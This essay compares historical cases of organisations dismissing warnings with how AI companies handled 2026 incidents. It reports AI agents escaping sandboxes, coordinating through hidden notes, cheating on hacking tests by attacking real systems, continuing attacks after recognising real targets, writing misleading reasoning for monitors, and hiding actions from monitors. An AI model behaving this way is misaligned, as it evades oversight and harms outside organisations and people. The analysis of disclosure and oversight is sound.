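In 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, told the company's top managers that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. Exxon then invested in its own climate research. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections in company records from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. It found that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the scoring method. On average the company's scientists had projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, which is close to what happened. Their average skill score was 72%, where 100% is a perfect forecast. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented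 to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared Exxon's internal documents with its newspaper "advertorials." Among those that took a position on whether people were warming the climate, about 80% of the internal documents accepted that they were, while 81% of the advertorials expressed doubt. Limits on fossil fuels threatened the company's main business. Journalists reconstructed the history in 2015 from archives and interviews with former employees, almost forty years after Black's briefing.

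Exxon encouraged doubts about climate change that its own research didn't support. It didn't quite conceal that research, because its scientists published much of their work in journals. Government scientists were also reaching the same conclusions in public, so a diligent official could have learned everything important without Exxon's help. ExxonMobil denies encouraging unsupported doubts and says its critics quote selectively from an honest internal debate. Some early uncertainty was real, but it's hard to explain why Exxon expressed so much more of it in its advertisements than in its files.

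In January 1954 the main American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to help research the question. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. In 1985 another Brown & Williamson lawyer proposed removing sensitive research from the files and shipping it abroad. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

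That same year an anonymous sender posted thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's documents to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. Lawsuits soon forced the industry to release millions more. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. The companies had sent their own research overseas, which they would have had little reason to do if they had sincerely misjudged it.

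### Boeing between two crashes

Boeing and its regulator had a public warning on October 29, 2018, when a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had falsely indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing had strong reasons to present MCAS as a minor feature. It was competing with a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

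After the Indonesian crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS, began rewriting the software and maintained that the plane was safe because pilots could follow an existing emergency procedure. It had some evidence for this, since a different crew had met the same fault in the same plane a day earlier and landed safely. But an extra colleague in the cockpit had helped that crew, so their success was weaker evidence than it looked.

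The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, estimated in December 2018 that about 15 more Boeing 737 MAX planes could crash over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed their software. It let the planes keep flying because it believed its warning to pilots would contain the risk until Boeing finished the fix. On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA followed two days later. The public learned of the estimate in December 2019, when the House committee released it.

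The FAA didn't profit from selling planes, but it had delegated much of the work of checking Boeing's designs to Boeing employees. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A regulator that judges evidence fairly can still reach the company's conclusion if the company chooses the evidence. The FAA's decision in December is harder to blame on Boeing, because the FAA's own analysts had produced the alarming number.

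Boeing had defended the 737 similarly before. *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (Dekker and Nyce, 2013) describes two earlier crashes after which Boeing's representatives insisted that the pilots had pressed the wrong rudder pedal. The rudder's control units later turned out to need a very expensive repair, and there were no more crashes of this kind after it.

### The reactor at Chernobyl

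Soviet officials also had earlier warnings, and they could keep them from almost everybody. The control rods in Chernobyl's type of reactor had graphite sections at their lower ends. Operators insert control rods to slow the nuclear reaction, but in some conditions the graphite briefly sped it up in the lower part of the core as the rods went in.

An accident at a plant near Leningrad in 1975 showed that the type of reactor used at Chernobyl could become unstable, and tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983 revealed that inserting the control rods could raise its power instead of lowering it. According to a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's nuclear agency, the designers wrote to other plants about the rod problem and promised changes, but didn't make them in time. They apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.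 Those conditions occurred at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, and power surged when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button and the rods went in.

A full correction would have meant taking reactors out of service in a country that relied on them for electricity, and admitting a flaw in a prized Soviet design. Secrecy made the correction easier to put off. The operators at Chernobyl did not know the lessons of the Leningrad accident, and the country had no free press or independent regulator to ask about them. The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl disaster only on April 28, after radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden.

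At an international meeting in Vienna in August 1986, the Soviet delegation put most of the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the operators, and foreign experts largely accepted this until a 1992 report. Dekker and Nyce quote the sociologist Charles Perrow on why inquiries so often blame operators: a faulty design means enormous costs for shutdowns and repairs, while a faulty operator means some advice about better training. The operators had broken rules, so the official story was partly true, which helped it last. Valery Legasov, the chemist who led the delegation, later called the accident the culmination of how the Soviet economy had been run for decades.

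### Who could afford to stop?

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group worried about creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. Nobody had been hurt, and the group had no proof that anybody would be. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

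The scientists gave something up by pausing, since they were competing for discoveries and a forbidden experiment might have made one of them famous. But the pause covered only a few kinds of experiment and lasted months, so they could work on something else. Hardly anyone had a product to sell yet, and Genentech, which pioneered the commercial use of the technique, wasn't founded until 1976. Most of the American laboratories depended on the same public funder, which backed the pause and could refuse money to a rival who ignored it. A scientist who stopped could therefore expect others to stop too, an assurance that the AI companies in the racing models don't have.

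Some of the biologists were partly self-interested, hoping that regulating themselves would keep politicians from doing it. Later experience suggested that most of the work was much safer than they had feared, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret the pause. The case shows that experts will sometimes stop work because it might be dangerous, but nobody can show that the pause prevented a disaster.

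In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after somebody put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The company warned the public, stopped advertising and recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of around $100 million. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from about 35% to about 8%. Johnson & Johnson brought Tylenol back in tamper-resistant packaging and within a year had regained most of its customers.

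Business schools teach Johnson & Johnson's 1982 Tylenol recall as a model of corporate responsibility, but it was an easier decision than the others in this section. The deaths were already national news, so the company had no private warning to suppress. The poisoner had apparently tampered with the bottles in shops, so the company could recall them without admitting fault. The recall cost less than 2% of a year's sales, and frightened customers would have stopped buying the capsules anyway. Johnson & Johnson faced a harder test with its baby powder. Reuters reported in 2018 that from the 1970s on, some of the company's tests had found small amounts of asbestos in its talc, and that it hadn't told regulators. The company disputes this and says its talc was safe. If Reuters is right, a company's behaviour in one crisis is a poor guide to how it will behave when it has more to lose by being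 open.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

Except for the DNA pause, all these cases became famous because people died or the harm was enormous. They can help explain how people dismiss a true warning, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. According to Vaughan, the shuttle had more than 700 parts in the same category of danger as the booster seals. Engineers had accepted known risks in other parts too, and most of those parts never destroyed a shuttle. A fair test of NASA's judgement would have to include the risks it accepted without harm and the launches it delayed for faults that might never have mattered.

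Knowing the outcome also distorts the evidence that investigators collect. Vaughan found that of the 15 working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. In 1977, a NASA technician, Leon Ray, wrote that making "no change" to the booster design was unacceptable, and he later worked on the changes. The Commission reported that he had described the design itself as unacceptable. Investigators had three months and searched the files by keyword, so they tended to find sentences that seemed to predict the disaster.

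The records are uneven. Historians know so much about tobacco because courts forced the companies to open their files, and about Challenger because a president ordered an inquiry. Most organisations that dismiss a warning never face a court order or an inquiry, particularly if nothing goes wrong. Dekker and Nyce recount that two years before the well-known Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, the tanker Stuyvesant leaked about a million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Alaska. The oil never reached the shore, and few people noticed.

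## Have AI companies ignored or withheld warnings?

Most of the evidence about how AI companies treated warnings in 2026 comes from the companies' own reports, journalists and staff.

### Emails about monitoring

The most direct accusation that an AI company ignored its staff appeared in the New York Times on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the full text in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no new safeguards.

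The reporters saw messages, so the evidence is stronger than two people's memories. But the article doesn't quote the executives, and the claim that nothing changed depends on the employees, who spoke anonymously. The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, though it recognises "a need to move faster" on security. The article reports no denial that the exchange took place.

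The most charitable interpretation is that the executives thought the existing monitoring was good enough and mentioned the deadline only to explain why they wouldn't add more. Executives at a large company get many complaints, and nobody would have written about these two complaints if the models had worked as intended.

Even so, the employees had raised the chance of harm, and the executives reportedly answered by talking about the downsides of delay. An executive who had looked into the danger and found it small would normally say so. The answer doesn't reveal what the executives believed about the danger, so it can't show that they were rationalising. If the account is accurate, they may not have considered how likely harm was.

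Outside security researchers told the Times about similar treatment. In July a company called Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, said that its report of a serious flaw went unaddressed until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI says it acted on such reports immediately. These cases make the employees' story more believable, but they concern ordinary software flaws, and OpenAI did reward the people who found them.

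### Six weeks of signs before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI has published the best evidence that it missed warnings. In May 2026 it was training research models to work as agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It meant to keep many of these agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they got around both restrictions by misusing an internal service that supplied them with software. They also began leaving notes for one another on that service.

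According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both from August 26, an internal team noticed in late May that one agent was using the notes and others were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents taking a hacking test. They saw that the agents were exchanging notes and using the service to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

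A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. On July 5 responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the security flaws it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By the next day agents were back on the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the notes or understand their significance. But its responders had identified the notes eight days earlier, and another team had seen them in May. This is the pattern of the five weak signs, in which each team deals with its own case and nobody considers the cases together. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

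The most charitable explanation is that staff mistook the agents' behaviour for an ordinary security fault. Closing the hole is a good response to such a fault, but these agents were trying to cheat on a test, so they looked for another hole. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone mentioned a deadline on June 27. On-call staff also have far less to gain from a product launch than executives do, so the decision not to stop the test looks more like a misjudgement than motivated reasoning.

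In their emails, the employees had identified a real weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI runs an automatic review system on its public products but had not applied it to these tests. When it later ran the system on records of the break-in, the system flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. The Times doesn't report exactly what the employees asked for, so it is unclear whether following their advice would have prevented the break-in.

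Outsiders have confirmed what the agents did, but not what people at OpenAI knew. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says that this left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the text. METR also says that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing.

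OpenAI is therefore the only source for the June 27 decision. Its admission is credible because it had no reason to invent something so embarrassing, but it could have left out something worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, so investigators may learn whether it left anything out.

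OpenAI was much quicker to tell Hugging Face than it had been to notice the danger. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced a breach by an unknown intruder, OpenAI asked it, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Another alarm at OpenAI on July 19 led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI connected the two cases on July 20, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public on July 21. Unless the customer inquiry was a pretence, OpenAI didn't know on July 17 that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

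### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI took far longer to tell the Australian government about an earlier break-in. On June 18, one of its agents researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, mainly from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, during a review of billions of past agent runs, but OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10.

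55 days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, and another 29 before it told the victim. The documents are good evidence of when the email arrived. The August date depends on OpenAI's word, and if OpenAI discovered the break-in earlier, it waited more than 29 days to tell the victim. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

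An innocent explanation is plausible. The security team had a huge number of records to go through, and it wrote to an inbox that the agency provides for reporting security flaws. In the email, the team said that an OpenAI model had got in, described what the model had read and offered a briefing. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records. Services Australia hadn't noticed the intrusion, so OpenAI could have said nothing if it had wanted to conceal it.

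But the security flaw in the portal stayed open while OpenAI prepared its account, and someone else could have exploited it. OpenAI had shown in July that it could move fast, when it told the maker of its internal software service about a flaw one day after opening a security incident. It also had an Australian team, which could presumably have found a better contact than a public inbox. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice "unacceptable".

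Altman also met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. If Altman already knew about the break-in and didn't mention it, that would be much closer to concealment, but the August record shows only that his security team knew.

The dates also raise a problem for OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in. On August 26 OpenAI called that break-in "an outlier scenario" that had required a rare combination of circumstances, including impossible tasks and agents that influenced each other. Two weeks earlier, its security team had documented the Medicare break-in, by an agent doing ordinary research. The report's writers may not have known about Medicare, or may have meant only that a coordinated swarm was rare. They also called the incident a "warning shot", which hardly plays it down. But "outlier" was reassuring, and OpenAI had evidence against it that readers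 lacked. If the writers did know about Medicare, the report would be a better example of rationalising than anything in the employees' emails.

The government was slow too. Services Australia first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, took the portal offline on September 15 and rated the incident "low" in impact. On September 18, the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, texted that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Staff were still checking what the agent had done, but the portal had been offline for three days, so publicity could no longer have helped an attacker get in. Albanese's office heard about the incident on September 19, and he told the public on September 23.

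Slow handling explains most of this case. OpenAI disclosed the break-in without a journalist asking about it. The government was slow too, which shows how easily a message can be delayed even in an organisation with nothing to gain from ignoring it. But OpenAI's decision to wait until it could give a complete account, while the portal was exposed, is still hard to excuse.

### Google in 2026 and OpenAI in 2023

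Google's three break-ins of May 2026 happened during a test of its Gemini models, and Google confirmed them in September after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Times reporters write that such attacks happened without the developers' knowledge, so Google probably didn't know at the time, but the date it found out isn't public.

Google's delay looks worse because OpenAI's announcement on July 21 had given every developer a reason to search its old tests, and on July 30 Anthropic had urged them all to do so. Anthropic had taken two days to find its own break-ins. Google's records may have been harder to search, or it may have been checking what it found. Otherwise, it either started searching late or searched earlier and kept quiet about what it found, and the order of events can't show which.

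OpenAI chose not to tell the public about a security breach in 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they didn't tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

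Executives knew about the breach and decided to keep it inside the company, although it was carried out by a person and so wasn't a warning sign about a model. Whether they were concealing it depends on who had a claim to know. Companies often keep quiet about a theft that harms no customer, and OpenAI's board did hear about this one. The government had a stronger claim, because a foreign state might have wanted those secrets and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to judge who the hacker was.

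Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned the board in a memo that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign spies. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He linked his dismissal to the memo, but the company denied any connection.

### Companies that told people quickly

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on July 16, three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company didn't yet know whose agents were responsible or whether they had reached customers' data, and promises to contact anyone affected. As a precaution, it recommends that users replace their access tokens, the keys that let software into their accounts, and review recent activity. OpenAI could have sent Australia a similar preliminary notice in August. Hugging Face had an easier decision because it was the victim, though it still had to admit that flaws in its own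 systems had let the intruder in.

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during its hacking tests. It began reviewing the tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found the break-ins by the next day. The earliest dated to April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company notified the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

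Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The models were told in the test instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was on. This is Anthropic's own account, though the company said it was arranging for METR to review the transcripts. If it is accurate, nobody at Anthropic knew about the break-ins between April and July, so the company wasn't hiding them.

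Anthropic could have known about the problem earlier. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. In each run, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, and it continued anyway. Anthropic therefore had an unread warning in its files for months. It concedes that it and its partner could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that monitoring the tests as they ran would have exposed the problem sooner.

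Anthropic's interpretation also deserves some suspicion. It calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and contrasts them with OpenAI's. The false instructions support this interpretation, since a model that thinks a company is fictional has less reason to leave it alone, but the four runs of Opus 4.7 count against it. Anthropic also expresses "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model stopped once it realised its target was real, although it admits that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. It might have given a single case less weight if the newest model had behaved worst.

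Anthropic's interpretation may be mild rationalising, or it may be a fair reading by people who know the models well. The company published the facts that count against its interpretation, so outsiders can use them to dispute it.

### How long each disclosure took

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
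| Hugging Face break-in, response by OpenAI | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20 (7–9 days later) | July 20 (same day) | July 21 (1 day later) |
| Hugging Face break-in, response by Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | The week of July 13 | July 16, by public notice | July 16 (3 days after it ended) |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April 2026 | July 24 (3 to 4 months after the first) | July 27 (3 days later) | July 30 (3 days later) |
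| Medicare portal, OpenAI | June 18, 2026 | By August 12 (up to 55 days later) | September 10 (29 days later) | September 23 (13 days later), from the Australian government |
| Gemini break-ins, Google | May 2026 | Date not public | Date not public | September (about 4 months after the test) |
| Security breach at OpenAI | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Staff and board in April 2023 | July 2024 (about 15 months later), from a newspaper |

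In the Anthropic and Medicare cases, the companies took longer to discover the break-ins than to report them. If companies had to report incidents within a few days of finding them, Australia would have been told almost a month sooner, but the break-in would still have gone undiscovered for 55 days. Such a rule would also give companies another reason not to look for break-ins.

OpenAI appears in half the table's rows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and lead author of *AI 2027*, told the Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI. He accused the company of very bad security and sloppy training, though he thought other companies were not much better. The table can't be used to check whether OpenAI is worse, because it includes only incidents that somebody found and made public. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing billions of runs, and a company that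 searches more may appear more often.

### What can witnesses establish?

*AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report from November 24 (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Multiple employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

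OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company addressed whether its executives are out of touch. The most innocent explanation is that executives have heard the same warnings as their staff but weigh them differently.

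Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate exists, but not how many employees share a view. If only 1% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees thought their executives were out of touch, that would be about 53 people, more than enough to supply a reporter with sources. If most of them thought so, the article could look much the same. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a journalist. Anonymous sources are more useful when they describe something an investigator could check. For example, sources told Mills that some internal models write misleading "cover story" reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Test records could confirm or refute that, but no record would settle whether an executive is out of touch.

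People who resign publicly put their names to their claims, so readers can at least judge what they were in a position to see. Jacob Coxon announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that neither company immediately responded. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

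Coxon could compare two companies from the inside, which few people can do. But he was judging their priorities, and Huamani's report describes no particular warning that either company had suppressed. Colleagues who saw the same things could reasonably disagree with him. His resignation from a well-paid job is good evidence that he meant what he said, but he could still be wrong about the companies.

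David Robinson's account is more useful here because he was OpenAI's safety transparency lead. He left after more than three years. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that, in an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's safety culture broken and said it fixed problems only once they emerged. OpenAI's own timeline supports him on that point. In July the company closed the holes it knew about, restarted the tests two days after opening the incident, and lost control of the agents again within a day.

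An innocent explanation is that any company building something new learns partly from its mistakes, and that people who leave tend to remember the arguments they lost. Robinson's main complaint was that OpenAI worked too fast and with too little redundancy. In the account by Tom's Hardware, he doesn't accuse the company of hiding a particular finding. Someone responsible for safety transparency would have been well placed to notice hidden findings, so this is weak evidence against widespread concealment, unless a confidentiality agreement kept him from saying more. He wrote that he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that the pace of work had made this nearly impossible.

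## When have AI companies stopped or delayed work at their own cost?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all stopped or delayed work in 2026, citing safety. These decisions are the best evidence that AI companies don't always put money and competitive position ahead of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the companies gave up.

### OpenAI's August pause

When OpenAI learned in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed the tasks one at a time to decide which could safely restart, according to its August 18 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on the latest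 models it planned to release.

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer to test its safeguards on smaller runs and gather more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

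OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but these are hard to quantify. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts told Fortune the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI. The new monitoring is a lasting expense, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI kept working on customer products throughout, so the pause delayed work on future models but probably had very little effect on current revenue.

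Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI paused any AI development over safety, but OpenAI had already halted one internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) explains that a few staff had been using a model trained for long tasks when it began to fail in ways that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, though no victim or journalist seems to have forced it to, and used the failures to build new tests.

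### The decision on Astra

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a goal.

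The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and told the White House it would delay the release. Unlike the fictional committee in *AI 2027*, OpenAI did this before it knew the model had crossed the threshold.

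On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In tests, the model had broken out of a well-defended browser and taken control of the computer running it. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips. The company therefore had a great deal of money invested in a model it had just rated Critical.

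OpenAI argued that it could release Astra because the new safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to satisfy the company's framework. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way 56% of the time, and Astra never tried. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop Astra partway through a task, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

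These are real improvements, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. A model that recognised the second test as a test would also score zero. OpenAI relied partly on reading Astra's chain of thought, but Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI also made the judgment itself, while it was rewriting the framework that set the threshold.

The framework made OpenAI slow down, which is decent evidence that a commitment made in advance can affect what a company does. But the framework left OpenAI to decide when it had done enough. Nobody outside the company knows how long Astra was delayed, because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date.

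### A second escape in September

On September 20, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. OpenAI paused both training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this work resumed on October 1. OpenAI did not announce this until October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so a rival that had paused in sympathy could have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI restarted.

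During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training, and that it found no easy way agents could have escaped while evading its monitors.

The pause was clearly more than symbolic, since OpenAI used it to look for flaws and found some. But the company had also tested its defences in August and judged them good enough to restart, and a more thorough search then might have found some of the same flaws. Outside checks were also limited. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told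 the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company said it needed to balance the new model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Months earlier, executives had reportedly answered two employees' worries about monitoring by pointing to the release schedule. OpenAI had suffered a very public break-in between the two decisions, so its executives may have changed their minds about the danger, the damage another scandal would do, or both.

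### What Anthropic held back, and what it didn't

Anthropic's longest delay came before the summer's break-ins and before OpenAI began to slow down. It held back Mythos, its most capable hacking model, from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote on X that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company by Tech Trenches.

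The same month it began holding Mythos back, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. In its revised policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Anthropic was now using the earlier argument about careful companies to justify a weaker commitment.

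Anthropic applied this policy in a 186-page risk report published on August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause. Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of serious misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents.

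Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* describes Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model in the same report. Anthropic found it noticeably better than its released models at many internal tasks and had no plans to release it. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic admitted it was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements.

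Model 2 is a poor example of restraint, because Anthropic doesn't seem to have given anything up by not releasing it. The company said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release. Model 2 was also doing the kind of work that goes into building a successor, so the risks of internal deployment remained.

Anthropic had found more risk and had less confidence in its measurements, but still concluded that it could carry on. The report's conclusion could be right, since a risk can rise from very low to low and remain worth taking. But without a number for "low", or a level of risk at which Anthropic would stop, outsiders can't tell whether any plausible finding would have changed that conclusion.

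Anthropic said in an August 31 post that over the summer it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In the autumn it also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time".

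Within about ten weeks, Anthropic had gone from arguing that no pause was necessary to delaying its next model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He had given a different reason in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically" faster since roughly the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. That is a respectable reason to change one's mind, though it also suggests that the August report was too confident.

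Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, with over 100 more to follow, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that it kept updating its top models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next one, but it exempts safety and security work, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which work that is.

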